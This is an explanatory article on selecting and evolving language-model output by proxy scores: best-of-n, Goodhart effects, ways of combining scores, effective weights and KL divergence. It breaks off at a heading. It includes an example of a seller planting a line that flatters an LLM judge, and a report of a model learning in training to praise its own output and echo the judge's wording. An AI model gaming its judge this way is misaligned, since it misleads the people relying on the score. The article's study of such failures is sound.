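# Selecting and evolving generated text by proxy scores

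## What it means to select or evolve text by a score

A language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different texts, some better than others. To select text by a score, a program uses the model to generate many versions, gives each a numerical score, and keeps the one that scores highest. Evolutionary search then makes new versions from the high scorers, scores those, and repeats the process. Developers have applied these methods to tasks including question answering, summarization, translation and story writing.

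A language model, the generator, writes texts for a prompt, and these texts are the candidates. A proxy score gives each candidate a number, and a selection rule determines which candidates are kept, usually by taking the highest number.

The score is a proxy because it stands in for something the program cannot measure. OpenAI gives the example of "How helpful is this response?", a question its developers would like to optimise for. Answering it requires a person to check the response carefully, which is impractical for every candidate, so the developers optimise a number that is easier to compute. In this example, helpfulness is the true quality. Experiments can only approximate true quality, using human ratings or a second evaluator that the experimenters trust more than the proxy.

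Most proxy scores for text draw on two kinds of component, rule-based checks and model judgements. A rule-based check is a deterministic test, such as a length limit or a count of banned phrases. A composite score uses several components. A gate is a component that can reject a text regardless of its scores on the others.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to give any text a numerical score. People read two texts written for the same prompt and say which is better, and training then fits the scores to their answers. The usual link between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models with human feedback, sets it out as

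$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split among readers, a lead of one point predicts that 73% of them prefer A, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Only differences carry meaning here; a score of 3.1 on its own says nothing. The lecture also points out how much goes into the one number. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all end up in it, so a text can make up in charm what it lacks in accuracy.

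An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one text, writes out its reasoning, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two texts and picks the better one. A judge can also work from a reference answer or from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it marks one by one. Some researchers count judges as a kind of reward model, but a developer can change a judge's criteria by editing its prompt, while a reward model's criteria come from its training data.

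Judges are also noisy. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same 29 pairs of texts fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. These pairs were hard to judge because both texts typically scored above 9 out of 10, and verdicts should be more consistent when one text is good and the other bad. But selection produces the same kind of close comparison, because the more candidates a program draws, the more nearly equal ones it has at the top.

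### Best-of-n and evolutionary search

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n:

1. Draw n texts from the generator for one prompt.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the text with the highest score.

This kind of reranking is older than today's language models. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), researchers first used it in parsing and speech recognition. It works with any scoring function and any generator, including a commercial model that the user can reach only over the internet. The computation required usually grows in proportion to n.

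Evolutionary search runs in a loop over a population of texts. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) describes a version for planning problems stated in ordinary language:

1. Score every text in the population. In this setting the proxy score goes by the name of fitness function.
2. Select parents by chance, with better odds for fitter texts.
3. Alter them. A language model, following a prompt, combines the parents ("crossover") and may change the result further ("mutation").
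4. Repeat with the new texts.

Unlike training, best-of-n and evolutionary search leave the generator's weights unchanged. The weights are the numerical parameters that determine how probable each text is. In reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, a high reward changes them so that similar texts become more likely from then on. Because best-of-n doesn't improve the generator, it must generate n new texts for every prompt, and it can return only what the generator writes unaided. Evolutionary search can go beyond that because the prompt for each new round includes earlier winners.

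### Four descriptions of a kettle

Suppose a shop wants a short description of a travel kettle. The generator writes four. Each description's score is the judge's mark out of 10, plus 2 points if it has 40 to 60 words.

| Candidate | Words | Length check | Judge's mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: capacity, voltage and boiling time in plain sentences | 34 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: "engineered for the modern explorer", nothing on voltage | 52 | +2 | 8 | 10 |
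| C: all the facts, with one sentence twice over | 47 | +2 | 7 | 9 |
| D: all the facts, then a guide to descaling | 88 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B wins, although a person packing for a trip abroad would have picked A, which is quick to read and makes clear whether the kettle works on a foreign socket. Each component of the score is reasonable, since shops do want descriptions of a certain length and B is fluent enough that a mark of 8 is unsurprising. A lost because it fell six words short and the judge did not mark B down for omitting the voltage.

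Obvious fixes don't help much either. If failing the length check disqualifies a candidate, A and D drop out and B still beats C. If the shop drops the check, D wins, even though it includes the descaling guide. The result is also sensitive to noise in the judge's scores, since one point less for B would leave three candidates tied.

Scoring models can miss the right text among four. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) assembled 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles and had language models write, for each response, a prompt that only that response suited. They then tested 24 reward models, including LLM judges. The best model ranked the fitting response first 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best accuracy on pairs was 69.97%. Lower accuracy with four responses is expected, since the fitting one has to beat all three others. The benchmark measures fit to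 a requested style and is difficult by design, so it doesn't give a general error rate for best-of-n. It does show that accuracy on pairs, which people often report for reward models, overstates how well a model picks the best of several responses.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about optimising a stand-in is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

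*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. This definition is more usable than the popular version of the law, which is too strong if taken literally. It would mean that choosing by a score never works, so there would be no reason to use best-of-n.

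Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If the score equals true quality plus a random error, then choosing the highest score also favors a large error. Among fifty summaries of about equal merit, the one with the top score was probably lucky, and its score will tend to drop if the judge marks it again. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, because in their simple model the chosen text is still better than average, though not as good as its score.

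Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches texts unlike those on which the score was reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate it with length. If the longer answer was always the better one in a reward model's training data, the model's score rises with length without limit, even after extra length stops improving the answer. This does no harm among answers of ordinary length, but strong selection picks the longest answers, for which the score is wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases, and a small trial may not reveal it.

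Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the measure. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so length and quality are correlated, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Sources disagree about whether the term also covers selection. Gao and colleagues think it does, because a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality will lead best-of-n to choose longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that choosing among existing items can produce only regressional and extremal effects, and that a causal effect needs an intervention. Their definition excludes best-of-n, and it excludes evolutionary search only if the alterations don't depend on the score. If the rewriting prompt includes "make it longer" because long texts have scored well, the program is intervening on the measure. Their definition seems more useful, since a rewriting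 step can add a feature in amounts that the generator would rarely produce on its own.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. If the shop lets sellers submit descriptions and publishes whichever gets the best mark, a seller who knows that the judge is a language model can add a line telling it that experts have verified every word. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the scorer creates the problem by offering a reward, as when a shop pays copywriters by the judge's mark and they write for the judge. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial effects, because they thought the GPT-3 models they used were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. They warn against extrapolating from those models.

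All four can lead to gaming, in which the proxy score rises because of features that do not improve the text. Gaming does not require intent. It happens, for example, when an answer wins a best-of-n draw because it is padded.

### Less gain, no gain, or harm

When a score has gone up but overstates the quality of the text, any of three quite different things may have happened. The invented figures below are for a program that draws more and more candidates per prompt, with true quality on the same scale as the score.

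| Candidates | Proxy score | Quality, if it rises less than the score | Quality, if it stops rising | Quality, if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

If quality rises less than the score, selection still improves the text, but the score overstates the improvement. If quality stops rising, the extra candidates only waste money. If quality falls, the program has reached overoptimisation, and selecting from 64 candidates gives a worse text than generating one. The proxy score is the same in all three cases, so an experimenter needs a held-out evaluator to distinguish them, meaning a metric, judge or human panel that took no part in the selection. The experiment also has to use enough candidates, because the three columns are still identical at four.

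The types of Goodhart effect are loosely connected to these outcomes. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's only fault is independent, well-behaved noise, and true quality follows a normal distribution, quality must keep rising with the score. In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human raters, quality rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects.

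Majka and El-Mhamdi define similar cases for what happens as selection pressure increases without limit. In the "benign" case, the correlation between score and quality falls to zero among the top scorers, but quality keeps rising. Someone who inspects only the ten best-scoring texts may therefore find that the score doesn't rank them sensibly and wrongly conclude that it is useless, even though all ten are much better than a randomly chosen text. In the "weak" case, average quality stays below a limit that is lower than its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum. An earlier paper in the same framework, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), attributes much of the difference to how the score's errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors do little harm, but rare, enormous overestimates can cause higher scores to go with lower quality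 among the top scorers.

These results are limits, and a program with 64 candidates is far from them. Over a finite range, quality may improve steadily or rise and then fall, but Khalaf and colleagues derive two other possibilities. Quality may drop at first and recover under stronger selection, or it may decline from the first step, in which case the best value of n is 1, meaning no selection.

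## How rules and model judgements are combined into one score

Neither component of the shop's score was absurd, but together they picked the wrong kettle description. Scores in real use often have more than two components. Some are counts made by a short program, and others are a model's judgements. To predict what such a score will select, it helps to know what each component can detect and how much it affects the total, though the formula is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

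### What rules can detect

A rule-based check takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and shows exactly why a text failed. It suits mechanical requirements, such as a character limit or a format that another program has to read.

In other cases, the count is a proxy for the quality being measured. A check for the word "voltage" would have caught the omission in description B, but it would also pass a description that says "suitable for any voltage", even if that were false. A repetition count catches the doubled sentence in description C but misses a point made twice in different words.

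Designers who have a source text can also measure overlap with it. D2KLab's *StoryScore*, a Python library for scoring summaries of scientific papers, computes a weighted score from similarity to the paper, recall of its words and alignment with its title. It deducts points for repetition and for names of people and organisations that don't match the paper's. The name penalty catches an invented professor but not a wrong finding credited to the right laboratory. Overlap measures also give low scores to good texts that happen to be unlike the reference.

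Phrases are banned because language models overuse them. Thoughtworks, describing a method named Antislop, reports that some patterns are over 1,000 times more frequent in models' output than in human writing. But a phrase can be overused across millions of texts and do no harm in any one of them. *Slop Guard* (2026), a program that scores prose by rules alone, therefore raises the penalty each time a pattern recurs in a text. The first contrast of the kind "a tool, not a toy" counts once, the second 3.5 times and the third 6 times. A text with five unrelated faults loses fewer points than one that repeats the same fault five times, which seems better than a plain count that would score them equally.

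### What surface counts miss

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, compared such counts with the judgement of professional editors. "Slop" is a popular word for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. The researchers asked 19 people, from fields including journalism, linguistics and philosophy, to define it, and reduced their answers to seven faults: low density of content, irrelevance, factual error, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, decided whether each text was slop, and then marked the passages that showed one of the faults.

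Editors were more likely to call a text slop the more passages they marked in it (correlation 0.63). Irrelevance, low density and poor tone were the strongest predictors overall. Software can measure repetition and recurring sentence patterns, but the researchers found no adequate automatic measure of relevance, coherence or fluency, and checking facts without a reference requires a person. For example, all three editors marked a quotation about heatwaves because the article misattributed it, an error that no list of phrases would catch.

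The researchers then trained simple classifiers on every automatic measure they had. The best one used only grammatical features, such as the depth of the sentence tree, and outperformed those that used vocabulary. Given one text the editors had labelled slop and one they had not, it ranked the pair correctly about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Language models did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors and labelled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while people labelled about a third. The models' agreement with the editors, corrected for chance, was almost zero.

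That result needs some care, because the editors barely agreed with each other either. On the same kind of scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. No score could have matched all of them, and a fourth editor might have done no better than GPT-5. The models' leniency and their choice of passages to mark are more informative than the low agreement. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's, so the editors largely agreed on where a text went wrong. When GPT-5 worked from the full guide, at most 16% of the characters it marked lay inside a passage that a person had marked, though this is a stricter measure. When asked about one fault at a time, it marked 374 passages, compared with the 135 that people had marked, and the match was no better.

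The study also found that tone, coherence and density predicted the slop label in news articles, while factual error and poor structure predicted it in the short answers. A designer who sets weights for one kind of text therefore has little reason to expect them to suit the other.

### What model judgements add

Model judgements can at least respond to meaning, and the four usual forms of them fail in different ways.

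A reward model learns from readers' choices, so it can score relevance or tone without anyone having to define them. It also learns shortcuts, and Bharadwaj and others, cited by Shaib and colleagues, found that reward models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Because a reward model returns only a number, the developer can't see which of these raised the score.

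A single mark from an LLM judge is easier to steer, since the prompt can include an instruction such as "take off three points if the voltage is missing". But the mark is coarse, and on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10 many candidates tie, as kettle descriptions A and B did at 8.

Pairwise comparison can separate texts that would tie if each were scored alone. But it only shows which text is better, not by how much, so a program has to convert the result into a number, such as the share of rivals each text beats, before adding it to a length score. Comparing every pair also takes many more comparisons as the number of candidates grows, reaching 120 for 16 candidates.

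A rubric shows which criterion a text failed, but only among the criteria it lists. If the shop's rubric doesn't mention voltage, a description loses no points for leaving it out. Adding criteria helps, but longer rubrics tend to contain near-duplicates. A judge that scores "clear", "fluent" and "readable" separately may be counting one impression three times.

### Five ways of combining components

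The choice of formula alone can decide which answer wins. In this invented example, a judge scores three answers to a question for accuracy, relevance and clarity, each out of 10, and a rule counts banned phrases.

- The polished answer gets 3 for accuracy and 10 for each of the others, with no banned phrase.
- The accurate answer gets 8, 7 and 7, with one banned phrase.
- The adequate answer gets 7 for everything, with no banned phrase.

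In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the mark on criterion $i$, $w_i$ its weight, $m$ the number of criteria, $k$ the number of banned phrases and $\lambda$ the penalty for each.

| Combination | Formula | Polished | Accurate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (accuracy 0.5, the others 0.25) | $\sum_i w_i x_i$ | 6.5 | **7.5** | 7.0 |
| Mean of criteria | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i$ | **7.7** | 7.3 | 7.0 |
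| All-or-nothing | 1 if every $x_i \ge 7$ and $k = 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Gate, then ranking | rejected if $k > 0$, otherwise the mean | **7.7** | rejected | 7.0 |
| Weighted sum minus penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | $\sum_i w_i x_i - \lambda k$ | 6.5 | 6.5 | **7.0** |

Each of the three answers wins at least once. Most people who asked the question would presumably want the accurate answer, even though it contains a banned phrase, and only the plain weighted sum selects it.

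A weighted sum lets strength on one component make up for weakness on another. With these weights, a gain of two points in clarity offsets a loss of one point in accuracy. This is a problem for qualities where no such trade-off makes sense. For example, a medical leaflet that gives the wrong dose is unacceptable however well it reads.

A mean weights all criteria equally, but the score still depends on which criteria are listed. If six out of ten concern style, style makes up 60% of the score, even if nobody decided that it should. Long lists also dilute serious faults, since one failure among twenty pass-or-fail criteria removes only 5% of the marks. *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) derives its weights from the data instead. A judge marks each story on eight qualities, and principal component analysis turns the eight marks into one score by finding the weighted combination that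 varies most across stories. However, the combination that varies most is not necessarily the one that best measures quality.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a text passes only if it meets every criterion, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another. AdvancedIF, a project on instruction following, uses such a reward in training. This scoring loses information. If a candidate has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, independently, about 11% of candidates meet them all. With 16 candidates per prompt, roughly one prompt in six then produces no passing text, and its candidates all get the same score whether they missed one criterion or all ten. Passing texts also tie, so the score can't be used to rank them. One mistaken verdict by the judge is enough to fail a text that meets every criterion.

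Gates have the same problem with near misses, since kettle description A would be rejected for being six words short. They also don't help rank the texts that remain. In the table, a gate against banned phrases removes the accurate answer, and the inaccurate one wins because of its charm.

The size of a penalty determines how much extra accuracy makes up for a banned phrase. At a penalty below 0.5, the accurate answer in the table still wins, and at a large enough one the penalty acts as a gate. A designer who doesn't know how much accuracy should make up for a banned phrase has to guess a value in between. If a score starts at 100 and penalties are subtracted until it reaches zero, all the worst texts tie there, and an evolutionary search that starts from poor drafts has no way to rank them. *Slop Guard* replaced additive penalties with exponential decay, in which each further penalty removes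 a proportion of the remaining score, so the score keeps falling without reaching zero.

### Stated and effective weights

A component's influence on which text is selected is its weight multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of its scores among the candidates written for the same prompt. A component that scores all the candidates alike doesn't affect the choice, whatever its weight, because it adds the same amount to each. A designer who gives the judge a weight of 0.7 and a rule a weight of 0.3 probably expects the judge to settle most choices, but it may not if its scores vary much less than the rule's.

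Suppose the judge's marks for one prompt have a spread of 0.3, because the texts are all decent and the judge gives them all about 8. The rule's score has a spread of 2. The products are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the judge and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the rule. If the two components are independent, the correlation of the total T with the judge's mark J is

$$\mathrm{corr}(T, J) = \frac{w_J\sigma_J}{\sqrt{w_J^2\sigma_J^2 + w_R^2\sigma_R^2}} = \frac{0.21}{\sqrt{0.21^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.33$$

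where w stands for a weight, σ for a spread and R for the rule. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the rule. In terms of variance, the rule accounts for 89% of the differences in the total, although its stated weight is 30%. The program is in effect selecting by the rule and letting the judge break close calls.

Correlation between the components changes this further. If the rule gives higher scores to short texts and the judge gives higher marks to long ones, the two partly offset each other. With the products above, a correlation of −0.35 between rule and judge makes the total uncorrelated with the judge's marks, and a more negative correlation makes selection favour texts that the judge marks lower. Across the four kettle descriptions, for example, the total has a correlation of 0.71 with the length check and exactly zero with the judge's marks.

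Pass-or-fail checks have a spread that depends on how many candidates pass. For a check worth v points that a share p of the candidates pass, it is

$$\sigma = v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

so a two-point check has a spread of 1 when half the candidates pass, 0.44 when 95% do, and none when all do. In evolutionary search this means that the effective weights change while the search runs. Early on, a format check may decide nearly everything. Once the whole population passes it, the judge decides, and any flaw in the judge starts to matter much more than it did in the first few rounds.

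The usual remedy is to divide each component by its spread before applying the weights. In the example above, this is equivalent to using weights of 2.33 and 0.15, which restores the intended 7 to 3 ratio of influence. The spread must be measured among candidates for the same prompt. A judge may give easy prompts 9 and hard ones 4, which produces a wide spread over the whole dataset, yet score the candidates for any single prompt almost the same. Dividing by the dataset-wide spread would then shrink the judge's influence even more.

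Rescaling can amplify noise by giving the judge's scores a larger weight. A spread of 0.3 may be mostly noise, because judges contradict themselves on nearly equal texts. It is safer to check first whether the judge ranks the texts in the same order when it scores them again. If it doesn't, no weight will make it useful for that choice.

### Designs that only select text

Autonovel, a program from the AI company Nous Research, writes entire novels without training a model, by drafting, scoring, and then keeping or discarding each attempt. SourcePulse's summary, *autonovel*, describes five layers that the program develops together (voice, world, characters, outline and chapters) and two kinds of quality control. A mechanical scorer checks for clichés and other bad habits, and an LLM judge assesses the prose and its consistency with what the program has already established. Its first novel,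 *The Second Son of the House of Bells*, is a fantasy of 19 chapters and 79,456 words.

Most of the decisions depend on whether a score passes a threshold. According to the Spokes Wiki, the program keeps a chapter of the first draft if it scores above 6.0 and otherwise tries again. In a version for Anthropic's Claude Code that the developer tchr-dev published as *autonovel*, work on the chapters starts only when the groundwork scores above 7.5 and the invented history, or "lore", scores above 7.0. Requiring both makes sense, because an average would let excellent characters make up for an inconsistent world.

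Retrying until a draft passes makes a score threshold a weaker test. Suppose the threshold is 6, every draft of a chapter deserves a 5, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of one point. A single draft then has a 16% chance of scoring above the threshold, but the chance that at least one of ten drafts does is 82%.

Later the program revises the book until the scores stop rising, then sends the manuscript to Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model, which reviews it as a critic and as a professor of fiction. Anthropic's models also do the writing and the scoring. The process has no held-out evaluator, so a plateau shows only that the program has stopped finding changes that raise its own scores. tchr-dev reports that two AI detectors put the likelihood of machine authorship at 0% and 2.86% for one chapter from his port. These results are mainly evidence about the word lists, which target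 the same signs of machine writing as the detectors, and tchr-dev adds that detector scores do not guarantee quality.

Dramatica's *A Pipeline Is Not a Storyform* (2026) argues that the evaluator rewards craft, such as a rigorous magic system or well-placed plot beats, but cannot detect whether the story means anything. Dramatica sells a rival method built around its own theory of story, so the argument is partly an advertisement. But anyone can check its observation that Autonovel's record of its state lists 19 chapters, a summary file lists 23, and the instructions for its panel of simulated readers list 24. If this is right, some of the scores were for an outdated version of the book, and changing the weights would not correct them.

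Selection can also work on the instructions for a model instead of its output. Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown (2025), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models*, evolved prompts for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to use on questions about images. Their program draws two prompts at random, has a language model alter the fitter one, and puts the altered copy in the place of the loser. The fitness of a prompt p is

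$$F(p) = (1-\lambda)\,F_{\text{task}}(p) + \lambda\,F_{\text{aux}}(p), \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

where the first term is the average score on a random sample of questions and the second is the mark of a model that checks whether the prompt is coherent, explicit and properly formatted. Both run from 0 to 100. The critic is there to keep the search from drifting into prompts that work by accident and make no sense.

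The score weights accuracy at 0.75 and the critic's mark at 0.25, but accuracy probably has more than three times the influence, partly through chance. The method needs as few as 20 labelled questions per task. On a sample of 20, a prompt that gets half of them right has a sampling error of about 11 points, which becomes 8.4 points in the combined score. If the critic's marks for sensible prompts vary by 5 points, they change the combined score by only 1.25. A prompt that happened to draw easy questions could therefore beat a better-written and equally effective rival, unless the program tests both on the same sample.

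The questions in this design have right answers, an advantage that Autonovel lacks. The researchers could therefore set λ by trying several values and test the final prompts on other questions. The evolved prompts beat the plain model on six of nine tasks, tied on one and did worse on two. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.3% on questions about pictures but fell from 37.8% to 35.2% on geometry. When the program could also run the image-processing steps that some evolved prompts proposed, the gains were larger and geometry accuracy rose to 42.1%.

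### Rewards that train a model

A flaw in a score used only for selection does harm when a candidate happens to exploit it. If the same score is used as a training reward, the model can learn to exploit the flaw often, even if it rarely did so before. Designers of training rewards have therefore put more effort into preventing such exploits.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent, such as what a terminal will print after a command. An LLM judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The mean mark, multiplied by 5, gives a reward between 5 and 25. For some prompts, a program can also check the prediction, giving either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's rubric and the rule at a ratio of 9 to 1.

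Because the rubric part is a mean, high marks on some criteria can offset a very low mark on another. A prediction with 1 for factuality and 5 for each of the other four criteria earns 21 points, while one with 4 for all five earns 20. The team also tracked the five marks separately during training. Factuality improved most, by 11.3%, but stayed the lowest throughout, which could not have been seen from the reward alone.

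The rule has much more influence than the 9 to 1 ratio suggests. If the ratio means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, passing the check is worth 2.5 points, and a prediction would have to gain more than half a mark on each of the five criteria to earn as much from the judge. If half the attempts at a prompt pass and the attempts' average marks differ by about 0.3, the product of weight and spread is 1.25 for the rule and 1.35 for the rubric, so the two have nearly equal influence. This also applies in training, because the team's training method, GSPO, compares each attempt with others for the same prompt. When a prompt has no check, or every attempt passes it, only the rubric separates the attempts.

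The team had good reason to want a strong rule, because during training the model began to praise itself in its predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score. Such phrases don't affect the rule's score. The team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output is fixed, and gave it the prediction without the model's reasoning.

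The paper also tested two simpler rewards. In one, the judge compared the model's prediction with an earlier version's and chose the one closer to the real output. Training converged slowly because a win or a loss carries little information and the judge was inconsistent when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely converged because the judge often rejected nearly perfect predictions. These comparisons measure training stability, so they don't show which reward would pick the best text from a fixed set.

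Before this stage, the team had also used scores for selection. For each of 10,250 queries, it generated three examples, had a judge pick the best, and discarded the query if that example scored below a minimum. The remaining 7,094 examples became training data. The minimum is sensible because the best of three examples can still be too poor to train on.

A reward for medical questions relies on penalties. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a model to reason between one pair of tags and then give a multiple-choice answer between another. Earlier researchers had seen models state the answer at once inside the reasoning section, or put their reasoning outside it. The new reward subtracts a penalty for each:

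$$R = w_1 C - w_2 E - w_3 S$$

where C stands for correctness, E for the early-answer penalty, S for the structural penalty and each w for a weight. C is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if both are wrong. The published formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which is a likely case for a model that is looking for shortcuts. To detect an early answer, the program converts the reasoning section and a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" into vectors and measures how similar they are. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. The structural penalty is a fixed amount for too many words before the reasoning starts.

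Bin Tarek and Beheshti report less gaming than the baselines and good accuracy. The penalties cover only the two tricks that the designers knew about, and how well they deter those tricks depends on the weights. With invented weights of $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ and a similarity of 0.8, blurting out the right answer scores 0.6, while honest reasoning that ends in a wrong answer scores 0. The penalty makes reasoning the better choice if the two approaches are equally accurate. But with these values, blurting still scores higher on average if the model is right over 40 percentage points more often when it blurts. A long reasoning section might also hide the giveaway phrase, since the program compares the section as a whole and the rest of the text would lower the similarity.

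## What best-of-n selection does to an imperfect score

A score overrates some texts whatever its components, and best-of-n tends to return one of them. The harm depends mainly on how large the rare errors are and which texts they affect.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose a program draws 16 candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Someone then draws one more text from the same generator for the same prompt. All 17 texts come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of scoring highest. The fresh text comes out on top once in 17 times, and the rest of the time the returned text beats it. In general, the win rate against one fresh sample, measured by the proxy, is

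$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The best of n texts outscores a separate single draw with probability n/(n+1) under any score without ties, even one that assigns each text a random number. If a developer reports that the best of 16 beats a single draw 94% of the time, according to the reward model that chose it, that figure depends only on n.

The other basic quantity is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the generator's own. Rank every text the generator could write by its proxy score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average, over the texts that win, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them:

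$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. OpenAI points out that if a program keeps drawing texts until one falls in some accepted set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Best-of-16 therefore moves the distribution about as far as accepting only the top 16% of texts.

| n | Win rate by the proxy | KL divergence (nats) | Same KL as accepting only the top |
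|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.00 | 0.0045% |

The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes almost 16 times as much sampling and adds less than 3 nats. OpenAI reports that its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach the same divergence. OpenAI also warns that nats aren't equivalent across the two methods.

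The KL formula is exact if no single text has a positive probability of its own. Language models write discrete texts, so this is never strictly true. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If the generator's most likely text has probability δ, the true value is lower by at most

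$$2n(n-1)\delta$$

The most likely exact wording of a 50-word kettle description might have a probability of one in a billion, in which case the gap between the formula and the actual KL divergence is under 0.00001 nats at n = 64. For short answers the gap can be large. In the simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the score prefers one of them. The preferred answer is missing from n draws with probability $2^{-n}$, so it soon wins nearly every time and extra draws change little. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. The win rate formula n/(n+1) is also an upper bound. With ties counted as half a win, the actual win rate in this example levels off at 75%, because the fresh sample used for comparison is the same answer half the time. With Gemma 9B, a Google model, the KL formula was already loose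 at about 20 candidates for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

Coarse scores have the same effect on long texts. If half the candidates pass a pass-or-fail check and the program breaks ties at random, selection moves the distribution by at most 0.69 nats, however many candidates there are.

### Independent errors

Neither quantity depends on how accurate the score is. Accounting for accuracy requires an assumption about the score's errors, and the simplest is that they are unrelated to quality. Let V be a candidate's true quality and X the error, independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is U = V + X. It has as much noise as signal and picks the better of two random texts 75% of the time.

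The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The standard deviation of U is √2, so the winner's expected proxy score is 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in U, so on average half of any score is quality:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its score is error, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The winner has higher true quality than a fresh sample about 83% of the time instead of 94%.

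The score overstates the result at every n, but quality keeps rising. With standard deviations $\sigma_V$ for quality and $\sigma_X$ for error, and $m_n$ for the expected highest of n standard normal draws,

$$E[\text{quality of the winner}] = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}}$$

$m_n$ is 1.03 at n = 4, 1.77 at 16, 2.34 at 64 and 3.24 at 1,000, and it has no upper limit. More noise makes the gain smaller but never reverses it. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of quality, the highest-scoring of 16 texts is still 0.56 points better on average than a random text.

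### One exploit in a hundred

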